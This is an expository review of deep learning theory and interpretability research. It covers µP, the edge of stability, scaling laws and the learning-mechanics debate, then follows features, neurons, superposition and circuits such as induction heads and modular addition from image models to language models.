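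Maximal-update parameterization, or µP, sets how the initial weights and learning rate of each kind of layer change with the model's width, so that every layer learns as fast as it can without making training unstable. With Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, the learning rate for hidden and output weights is inversely proportional to the width, while the rate for the embeddings stays the same. The output weights start smaller than usual, and attention divides its scores by the head size d instead of the usual √d. An engineer can then find good hyperparameters (the learning rate and other settings chosen before training) on a narrow model and copy them to a wide one.

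*Tensor Programs V* tests this procedure on language models. To find settings for BERT-large, a text model with 350 million weights, it tries 256 combinations on a model with 13 million weights, using about as much compute in total as one full BERT-large training run. With the copied settings, BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, against 1.731 for an established, well-tuned version. Copying settings without µP made training diverge. For a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights, the settings came from a model with 40 million weights, and tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining. The larger model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and roughly matched the published GPT-3 model of twice its size.

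*Tensor Programs V* discloses two flaws in the GPT-3 comparison. The rerun mistakenly used an older form of attention, and the µP model ran at higher numerical precision because it kept diverging at the lower one, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from µP. There is cleaner evidence from a set of shallow transformers with widths from 256 to 32,768, all trained with the same settings under µP. The wider models matched or beat the narrower ones throughout training, apart from one brief stretch, unlike the networks that Vyas and colleagues widened under the other scaling.

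In theory, µP is unusually independent of architecture. According to *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023), its main theorem holds for every network and adaptive optimizer that one can write as a tensor program, including convolutional networks and transformers. In practice, each new component needs its own derivation. In *GQA-μP* (2026), Chickering, Wang and colleagues had to change the mathematics to cover grouped-query attention, which saves memory, because its weight matrices lack a property that the usual conditions assume. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, cites a large test by Lingle that confirmed that settings transfer but found that the transfer was sensitive to some architectural details. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) reports that the best settings for a short run need adjustment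 for a longer one.

The theory also only partly explains why the best learning rate transfers across widths. It shows that a network under µP approaches a limit as it gets wider, so the best learning rate must eventually settle. But transfer is useful only if the rate settles at widths where the network is still improving, or there would be no reason to train the larger model. *Tensor Programs V* calls this early settling a puzzle. The first formal proof of transfer across widths, by Hayou, covers only networks without nonlinear functions, according to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026).

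### How much practitioners need µP

Many current language models are mixtures of experts. In place of a single MLP in a layer they have many alternatives, the "experts", and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, extended µP's transfer rules to such models and compared them with a plainer method. The plainer method keeps the standard scaling, trains a few small models at several learning rates, and fits a curve to the best ones:

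η = 38.46 · N^−0.222 · D^−0.351,

where N is the number of weights and D the amount of training data. By this formula, doubling the data lowers the best learning rate by about 22%, and doubling the model lowers it by about 14%.

Zhou and colleagues used both methods to choose settings for a model with 4 billion weights and one with 12 billion, and trained each on 500 billion tokens. At both sizes, the fitted learning rate gave clearly better scores than the transferred one on English and Chinese knowledge tests. They also searched for separate learning rates for the embeddings, router, hidden layers and output layer, but the best separate rates were close to the shared one and brought no noticeable gain. They argue that AdamW, the version of Adam they used, already makes updates of similar size in every layer, which removes the imbalance that µP is supposed to correct. These results are strong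 evidence that a large model can do without µP, but weaker evidence against the theory, because the transfer method combined rules for width, depth, weight decay and training length from several papers, and an error in any of them could have worsened its results.

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, used the same optimizer but found that µP's advantage over standard scaling comes overwhelmingly from its higher learning rate for the embeddings. Raising that rate alone made training much smoother and improved transfer. This fits the diagnosis in *Tensor Programs V* that embeddings in wide models barely learn, but it conflicts with the finding of Zhou and colleagues that a separate embedding rate brings no benefit. The two groups trained different models under different conditions, so the disagreement is unresolved.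 Both results suggest that a practitioner could get most of the benefit without the full theory, either by fitting a curve or by changing a single setting.

### The edge of stability

The learning rate also limits how sharply curved a region of the loss gradient descent can settle in. Take a loss with a single weight, L(w) = ½Sw², where S is the curvature. Its gradient is Sw, so one step replaces w with

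w − ηSw = (1 − ηS)w.

Each step multiplies the weight w by 1 − ηS, where η is the learning rate and S is the curvature. The weight approaches the minimum at zero only if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which requires S to be below 2/η. For a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200. At a curvature of 150, the multiplier is −0.5, so each step moves the weight to the other side of the minimum, half as far away. At 210, the multiplier is −1.1, and after fifty steps the weight is more than a hundred times as far from the minimum as when it started.

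In a real network the curvature of the loss differs between directions, and its largest value is called the sharpness. Textbooks advise choosing a learning rate η small enough to keep the sharpness below 2/η. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when networks are trained on the full dataset at every step, the sharpness rises to about 2/η and hovers there while the loss continues to fall. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) show this pattern for three architectures on CIFAR-10. The sharpness levels off at a higher value when the learning rate is lower.

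Adding a second weight to the example shows why training does not diverge. If the sharpness S depends on another weight v, the loss is L = ½S(v)w², and its gradient with respect to v is ½S′(v)w². While w stays at zero, this gradient is zero and v does not change. Once w starts to oscillate, w² is positive on both sides of zero, so gradient descent steadily moves v towards lower sharpness. The sharpness drops below the threshold, the oscillations shrink, and ordinary training raises the sharpness again. Alex Damian and colleagues worked out this self-stabilization for general losses in 2022.

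Central flows, which Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, average out the swings and leave a smooth path. If only one direction oscillates, the path approximately obeys

dw/dt = −∇L(w) − ½σ²(t) ∇S(w),

where w now stands for all the weights and σ² is the average squared size of the swings, which takes whatever value holds the sharpness at 2/η. The first term is ordinary descent, and the second acts as a penalty on curvature. Simon and colleagues report that such equations closely match whole training runs of realistic networks for several optimizers. That is more than most theories of training can offer, but the result applies when every step uses the full dataset. Companies train language models on random batches, with adaptive optimizers, and Simon and colleagues say that a full extension to those conditions is still to come.

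### Scaling laws

A scaling law predicts a network's loss without describing anything that happens inside it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that the test loss of language models falls along smooth power laws as the number of weights, the amount of data or the computing budget grows. A common form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is the part of the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and researchers fit A, B, α and β to a series of smaller training runs. If β is 0.3, ten times as much data halves the last term. The cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D, so the formula also shows how to divide a budget. When α and β are about equal, model and data should grow at the same rate, which leads to fixed ratios such as the 20 tokens per weight mentioned earlier.

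Engineers routinely use such curves to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat. For instance, Zhou and colleagues trained their small models on about 120 billion tokens and used the data term to predict the loss at 500 billion. The general shape of the curve has stayed the same across many changes of model, but the fitted numbers hold only within one family of architectures. Theorists have proposed many explanations for the power laws, most of them based on structure in the data. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that none can reliably predict the exponents in advance, and regard such a prediction as the decisive test for any theory of scaling.

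Reinforcement learning needs a different curve. Its usual measure is the share of problems solved, which cannot exceed 100%, so progress has to level off. Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (October 2025), fitted an S-shaped curve to the reward R as a function of the computing budget C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

In the fitted curve, R₀ is the reward before training, A is the ceiling, B sets how steeply the curve rises, and C_mid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. In the experiments, some choices in the training recipe changed the ceiling, while others mainly changed how quickly the model approached it. A recipe that leads in a short trial can therefore fall behind in a long run. Researchers extrapolate from small runs in reinforcement learning as they do in pretraining, but the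 power law used in pretraining has not carried over.

### The case for a "learning mechanics"

In a paper published in April 2026 and revised that November, Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are the beginnings of a single science, which they call learning mechanics. They give five kinds of evidence: infinite limits, simple empirical laws, theories of hyperparameters, exactly solvable toy models, and behaviour that very different networks share. Jacot and Cohen are among the authors, so the paper is partly an argument for the field by the people who built it.

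The best-known toy model is the deep linear network, in which each layer only multiplies by weights. Its output is a linear function of the input, but its training is not linear, because the layers multiply one another. Suppose that the data contain a pattern of strength s, and that u is the strength with which a two-layer network has learned it so far. From a small, balanced start,

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

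Early in the training of a linear network, the learned strength u of a pattern grows roughly as e^(2st), where s is the pattern's strength in the data and t is training time. The network therefore learns strong patterns well before weak ones. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. However, the solution for u requires specially chosen starting weights and simplified data, and Simon and colleagues concede that no general framework yet covers networks that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights.

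Theorists also study limits of infinite depth, where they can scale each layer's contribution to the residual stream by 1/depth or by 1/√depth. In transformers the two choices lead to qualitatively different solutions, and nobody yet knows which limit matters more. All this work assumes what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, that a real network is a rough approximation to an infinite one and that its finite size saves money but brings no other benefit. They describe the hypothesis as unproven and say that a general benefit of finite size that nothing else can provide would refute it. µP removes the penalty for extra width seen in the widening experiments of Vyas and colleagues, so those experiments don't appear to refute the hypothesis.

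Similar behaviour across different networks is the most direct evidence on whether findings survive a change of architecture. Image generators built as transformers and as U-Nets, a convolutional design, produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Other studies found that as language models improve, their representations grow more similar to those of vision models. If the structure of the data causes these similarities, a theory developed on one architecture should hold for others trained on similar data. However, Simon and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which the apparent convergence depended crucially on how researchers measured similarity.

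### Chan's criticism and partial retraction

In *Quick Paper Review*, a response to the paper, Lawrence Chan found the case that some theory exists stronger than the case that it is broad or useful. Chan thinks the field has mostly explained facts that were already known. µP is the notable exception, but Chan argues that it can also be derived by experiment or from a toy model. Chan also reports hearing from engineers that academic theory of this kind had not helped them with large language models. Experiments by Zhou and colleagues, in which an empirical curve did better than µP, support part of this complaint. Chan adds that learning mechanics does not try to work out the algorithm inside any particular network, so it could not be used to audit one.

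A commenter on the review suggested that if sophisticated theories of learning explain so little about frontier models, the missing complexity may lie in the data. Chan replied that generalization also depends on the biases of the network and its training procedure, and asked why a theory of data would be any more useful. Simon and colleagues expect the field to need theories of both learning and data.

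A few days later Chan partly withdrew the criticism in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. Chan had credited µP to one gifted individual, Greg Yang, but after rereading the literature traced it to earlier work at Google Brain on how signals pass through random networks and to the mean-field theory of 2018. This work formed a research tradition that had built on its own results and made predictions that were confirmed in practice. Chan still considers the field's larger ambition far from fulfilled, because no theory establishes why overparameterized networks generalize, why particular architectures work or which features a network will learn. The evidence on µP supports the partial retraction, because the predictions about width were specific and largely correct, even if engineers have found other ways to choose a learning rate.

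### How these theories have lasted

Scaling laws have lasted best as descriptions. They hold over very wide ranges of size, and developers rely on them to plan expensive training runs, but they don't explain why the loss falls as it does. The edge of stability is a more detailed description and includes a mechanism, but its strongest evidence comes from small image tasks.

µP has lasted as a tool, and much of mean-field theory's practical influence runs through it. It crossed from image networks to transformers because its derivation depends on matrix multiplication and width, which both have. Its rivals are the fitted curves, which need no theory but require a new series of small runs whenever the architecture or the data change.

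The neural tangent kernel (NTK) limit now serves mainly as a cautionary example, because it exactly solves a different problem from the one real networks solve. But Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning changes a language model so little that the linear approximation nearly holds, so the theory may be adequate for fine-tuning even though it fails for pretraining. Researchers also use kernel methods to trace a model's outputs back to its training examples.

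Researchers have tested most of these theories on new architectures, but few on new training paradigms. *Tensor Programs V* warns that µP may not be enough for fine-tuning on small datasets, where overfitting matters more. Simon and colleagues list as an open question whether researchers can learn anything useful about reinforcement learning from solvable models. Researchers have a curve that fits the results of reinforcement learning, but no accepted explanation of the process that produces it.

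## Features, from image networks to language models

Theories of training describe how networks learn, but not what a particular network has learned. A separate line of research tries to find that out by examining neurons and the connections between them. It began with image classifiers. Researchers later applied its first claims to language models, revised them and, in 2026, returned to something close to the original version.

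### Three claims from an image classifier

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made three claims about neural networks. The first is that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions in its activations, often to single neurons. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can read as algorithms. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. Olah and colleagues called these claims speculative and modelled them on Theodor Schwann's three claims of 1839 about cells, the third of which was badly wrong.

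Olah and colleagues took their main examples from InceptionV1, a convolutional network that names the objects in photographs. One of its early layers contains neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron prefers one orientation, and together they cover the full circle. To check that these neurons detect curves, the researchers adjusted an image until it excited one neuron as strongly as possible, and the result was a curve. The photographs that excited the neuron most also contained curves at the expected angle. Artificial images of curves excited it strongly too, but straight lines and sharp corners did not. As the researchers rotated a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation began to respond.

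Other tests concerned the weights. A simpler curve detector in an earlier layer connects to the full detector through strong positive weights, which are arranged in the shape of the curve. Neurons in later layers use the full detector's output to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. Olah and colleagues also set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their account of the algorithm, and the handmade version behaved much like the original. Few findings about language models have passed a test this demanding. The tests on curve detectors could not rule out that a rare second kind of image also excites the neurons.

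Curve detectors are also the best case for universality. A companion article, *Curve Detectors*, reports them in every vision model the researchers had explored in detail. A plausible reason is that tracing outlines helps any network recognize objects in photographs, but that is no reason to expect curve detectors in a network trained on text.

Other neurons in InceptionV1 were harder to explain. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimized to excite it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no visible common element. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic. These neurons make circuits hard to interpret, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each could represent any of 25 relationships. The researchers suspected that the cause was a phenomenon they named superposition.

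### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Most neurons in language models appeared to be polysemantic. In a 2023 study, raters scored the neurons of a small one-layer transformer for interpretability, and the median neuron received 0 out of 14 points because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. That year, an OpenAI project used one language model to explain the neurons of another and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

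Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic had already worked out how superposition could produce such neurons in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their toy networks compress a list x of invented features into fewer numbers and then try to restore it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each column of W is the direction assigned to one feature, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. Suppose five features share two dimensions, with directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. If one feature is active at strength 1, its score before the offset is 1. The two neighbouring features score 0.31 (the cosine of 72°), and the two far ones score −0.81. An offset of −0.31 cancels the neighbours' scores and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which leaves only the active feature.

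The scheme fails when two features that are not neighbours are active together. Each scores 0.19, while the inactive feature between them scores 0.62, so the network restores the inactive feature and loses both active ones. Superposition therefore works only if features are seldom active at the same time. In the toy experiments, networks with frequently active features kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. As the features became active less often, the networks packed in more of them. Each of the pentagon's two dimensions lines up partly with several features, so a neuron aligned with one of those dimensions would respond to all of those features.

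A sparse autoencoder should be able to undo such packing, because its long list has a separate place for each feature. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding and trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer. The learned features were much easier to interpret than the neurons, but it remained unclear whether the method would work on large models. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model. The largest had 34 million features. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, and when the researchers amplified this feature, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

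The sparse autoencoder method had carried over from a very small transformer to a commercial one. This was weaker evidence for superposition, the principle behind the method, because a sparse autoencoder can find useful features in a network even if its neurons are hard to read for some other reason.

### Doubts about the learned features

If sparse autoencoders recover the units that a network uses, two of them trained on the same activations should find the same features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in 2025 on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Each autoencoder learned about 131,000 features, but the two shared only about 30% of them. The other features may still be real, since each run may have found a different subset of a larger set. But in that case no single run finds all the network's features, and a feature's absence from one run is poor evidence that the network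 lacks it.

A second problem is that a feature can make sense to a reader without correctly explaining the network. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) refers to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The usual statistics identified regions of its brain as responding to human emotions. Sparse autoencoders can similarly give plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random, and probes, feature attribution and some causal analyses have the same weakness. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives, with a stated margin of uncertainty.

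Sparse autoencoders also reconstruct activations imperfectly, so any circuit built from their features includes an error term that nobody can interpret. Barez and colleagues list further failures, including features that never activate, duplicates, and absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate in some cases because a more specific one activates instead. Researchers had accepted such flaws because they assumed neurons were worse.

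### The return to neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argued that earlier comparisons had been unfair to neurons. The output of an MLP layer is a sum,

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ,

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is the fixed vector that this neuron adds to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, but its output has only 4,096 entries, so every entry mixes contributions from many neurons. Earlier studies of circuits had used these mixed entries as their "neuron" baseline. Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves. The network applies its nonlinear function to each activation separately, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons.

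They tested both versions on grammatical agreement, such as the choice between "is" and "are" after "The parents". A gradient calculation ranked the neurons by their estimated influence. The researchers kept the top neurons, set all others to their average activation, and computed

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)),

where m is the average difference between the scores of the correct and incorrect verb forms, and "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. This is a form of the sufficiency measure described earlier. They tested necessity too, by removing only the circuit.

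Switching from outputs to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating influence closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, counting a neuron separately at each word position. The model was the same throughout, so much of the neurons' apparent untidiness came from how researchers measured them.

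Agreement in sentences built from four templates is a narrow task, and even a small circuit can still be hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace contained 257 neurons. They picked 23 by hand for their meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer. Across 50 similar questions, changing the strength of a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. This is good causal evidence about selected neurons, but Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

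*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) is a more sweeping reversal. In it, Cammarata, one of *Zoom In*'s two lead authors and now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation even for InceptionV1. The circuit that first suggested superposition seemed to spread a car feature over several dog neurons, so that later neurons could recover it from their combined activity. Cammarata re-examined the circuit and found no later neuron that used this combination, and knows of no second published circuit of this kind.

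Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes remained interpretable. The smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. Superposition would instead predict that unrelated concepts share neurons when neurons are scarce. On this evidence, the hard-to-interpret neurons of 2020 were largely a peculiarity of one architecture, which researchers had mistaken for a property of neural networks.

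In the essay, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". His rough estimate for the language model Qwen3-32B is that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Much of the remaining variety comes from what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", a phrase that does not contain "iy".

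Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Someone who saw only the finished "diy" neuron might well record two unrelated meanings. The estimate also changes with how many weak activations one includes, and Cammarata warns against treating it as precise. It isn't directly comparable with the 1.7% from 2023, partly because the two figures come from different models, tools and definitions. We can't tell from them alone how much neurons themselves have changed.

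*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) gave more exact measurements for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at every step, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, a second model was 95% accurate at telling passages that activated a neuron from random text, which is a fairly easy test. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values that a model had guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The descriptions worked best for strong activations, which also affect the model most.

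The sparsity result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23. With the same limit of 2.9% on the rise in loss, the share of neurons needed for each token fell as models grew, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose in all four families of standard models, though only by a factor of 1.4 in Granite. In the model that Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied, the share rises from about 8% to 18% when the count includes the "shared expert", which processes every token and which they had left intact.

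These results do not settle whether single neurons are readable, since a larger model may use a greater number of readable parts. But they weaken the hope that readable neurons would make a large model's individual predictions easy to follow. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts tokens before the neurons process them.

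### What a neuron adds

Most evidence for polysemantic neurons came from lists of the inputs that activate them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, looks instead at the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the answers are John the Ripper and John, and in both cases the neuron contributes the token "John". The neuron therefore has one simple function when judged by its contribution, even though it is polysemantic when judged by its inputs.

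In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that a contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Making the model misstate a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented something related to the fact. This answers an older objection that facts are too widely distributed to read from neurons.

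A neuron can score well on this measure if its effect is consistent, even when nobody could have guessed what would trigger it. That may be enough to explain an answer afterwards, but it is less useful for predicting when a neuron will activate, which is what the descriptions in the Goodfire study try to do. In *Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors.

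### Where superposition may remain

Readable neurons do not rule out superposition elsewhere in a transformer. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons across its 32 layers, and all of them write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 vectors can be mutually perpendicular in such a space, so the neurons' output vectors must overlap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, partly because having it in both places would create too much interference. If this is right, sparse autoencoders are better suited to the residual stream, where Anthropic applied them in Claude 3 Sonnet, than to neurons.

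Overlap in the stream makes connections hard to interpret. Multiplying one component's output vector by the weights another component uses to read the stream gives the apparent strength of their connection. But two components can have a strong apparent connection just because their vectors overlap, even if they are never active together. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call these accidental connections interference weights and note that many apparent connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens. In August 2026, three months before Shone and Dunlap's study, these Anthropic researchers still described the neuron basis as polysemantic.

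The idea that features are directions has drawn separate criticism. In its strict form, moving further along a direction means more of the same feature, and adding two directions gives both features. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single steering vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks at four different strengths, and two vectors that each steer well for one task but steer for an unrelated third when added together. Hewitt trained these vectors for the purpose, so they show that a direction can lack a fixed meaning, but not that this is common in ordinary use. The possibility is still a reason to test a steering vector at every strength one intends to use.

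### Do the same features recur?

The third claim of 2020 has had a harder test in language models than in vision. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds. They recorded activations over 100 million tokens and looked for pairs of neurons, one from each model, that consistently responded to the same text. Only 1–5% of neurons had such counterparts, and these neurons were usually easy to interpret.

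This result and the claim that most neurons are readable can both be true. Two models may divide the same material differently. For example, one may have a single neuron for cars while another has several for particular kinds of car. Cammarata's retrained image networks changed in this way with size, which suggests that exact matches between neurons may be too strict a test of universality. A list of neurons, like the sentiment vector in GPT-2, will seldom carry over to a separately trained model. It is more likely to survive fine-tuning, which reuses the functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, as Shone and Dunlap report in *Part 2*.

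One can also compare whole representations without matching any neurons. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared model of the world, even when some learn from images and others from text. They gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models. For each caption, they listed the k other captions with the most similar activations, and did the same for its picture. The alignment score is the average overlap,

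(1/n) Σ |N_text(i) ∩ N_image(i)| / k,

where n is the number of pairs and N(i) is the set of nearest neighbours of item i. With 1,000 pairs and ten neighbours, unrelated representations would score about 0.01.

Better language models aligned more closely with vision models, but the highest alignment scores were only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is full agreement, an overlap of fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether such a low score reflects strong alignment hidden by noise or large differences that remain to be explained.

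In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found that common measures of similarity favour large networks. Wider representations can raise a score by chance, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which researchers can report the best match. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the pairing of items between two networks, which destroys any real correspondence, and compared the original score with the shuffled ones. The correction removed most of the convergence found by measures that compare the overall shape of two representations. The networks still tended to place the same items close together, though the distances between those items differed.

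The remaining agreement between networks supports a weaker form of universality than the one in *Zoom In*. If two networks both represent a picture of a cat as similar to one of a dog, they have learned some of the same structure in the world, but they may have done so with different features and circuits.

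## Circuits, from small transformers to large ones

Two networks can do the same calculation with different features, so a circuit found in one might also appear in the other even if their individual neurons don't match. Researchers have worked out in detail how small transformers copy repeated text, add numbers and choose between two names. They have since looked for the same calculations in much larger models, with mixed results.

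### Copying with two attention heads

The induction circuit, which continues a repeated phrase, is easiest to follow on a short random sequence such as "fork blue nine fork". An attention head in an early layer attends from each word to the one before it and records that word in the residual stream. The position of "blue" now also carries the record "preceded by fork", and the position of "nine" carries "preceded by blue". At the final "fork", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, compares the current word with these records. The record at "blue" matches, so the head attends there and raises the score of "blue" as the next word. The rule works for any words, including in sequences that never occurred in training.

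The later head needs the earlier head's output, so a standard transformer must have at least two layers to form the circuit. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used this fact in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* to study in-context learning, meaning that a model predicts later words in a text better than earlier ones. They compared the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. In transformers with more than one layer, the gap grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats in a narrow window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer transformers showed neither change until the researchers altered the architecture so that each position could also carry information about the previous token. The same alteration made deeper models acquire in-context learning earlier.

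The strongest evidence comes from removing heads. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small transformers without MLPs, almost all in-context learning disappeared. In small transformers with MLPs, in-context learning fell greatly, but the result is harder to interpret because attention and MLPs may produce the effect together.

The researchers did not run removal experiments on their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion weights. They relied on individual examples and on timing, measured at as few as 15 points in a training run. One head in the largest model copied random sequences and also matched words across English, French and German. These findings make it likely that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in large models, but they don't establish that the heads account for most of it, because other mechanisms that combine heads from different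 layers may form in the same period of training.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) provides some of the missing causal evidence. After every induction head was removed, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights predicted invented token sequences no better than chance. A model with 3 billion weights got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect on any of the three models. Induction heads are unusually well suited to invented sequences, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary text.

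Even the two steps can differ between models. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another mechanism in GPT-2, which stores each token's position in the residual stream. In this mechanism, an early head finds the previous "fork" and copies its position, and the induction head attends to the next position. Both versions predict "blue", and a test that only checks for copying would count both as induction heads.

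### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all of these right but failed on the remaining pairs for about 10,000 passes through the training data, after which its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

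The network places each number on several circles. On circle k, adding 1 to a number rotates its position by k × 360°/113. The network mainly uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Take 100 + 50, which is 150 and leaves a remainder of 37. On circle 14, each unit is a turn of about 44.6°, so after full turns 100 lies at 140.2° and 50 at 70.1°. The two angles add up to 210.3°, which is the position of 37. The network stores sines and cosines instead of angles, and combines them with the identity

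cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

and its counterpart for sines. It then gives every possible answer c a score on each circle,

cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w is the angle of one unit on that circle. The right answer always scores 1. A single circle would leave little margin for error, because 45 lies only 3.2° from 37 on circle 14 and scores 0.998. On circle 35, however, the two are 172° apart and 45 scores −0.99. If all five circles counted equally, 37 would score 5 in total and 45 about 1.4.

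Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by intervening on the network. Removing the five key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. When they replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the cosines above, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The explanation could therefore replace the part of the network it described, as the handmade curve detector could in InceptionV1. Networks with other depths and other prime numbers gave broadly similar results.

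### A different algorithm for the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that very similar networks can add in another way, which they named the Pizza algorithm. They named the rotation method the Clock algorithm.

The Pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, 12 + 4, 1 + 3 and 10 + 6 all come to 4, and the midpoints of these pairs all lie on the line from 2 to 8. Every sum has its own line, so a network can read off the answer from the line nearest to the midpoint. This takes only averages and absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU. Rotation requires multiplying one input by another, which attention makes possible.

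The midpoint method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 both fall at the centre, although the sums differ. Networks compensate by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. In one network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%. This weakness appears in the scores as an extra factor:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

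In a network whose attention Zhong and colleagues fixed at a constant value, this formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with 75% for the rotation formula. As they gradually restored normal attention, networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks switched at higher levels of attention. Fully trained networks of both kinds answered every question correctly, so nobody could tell them apart by their answers.

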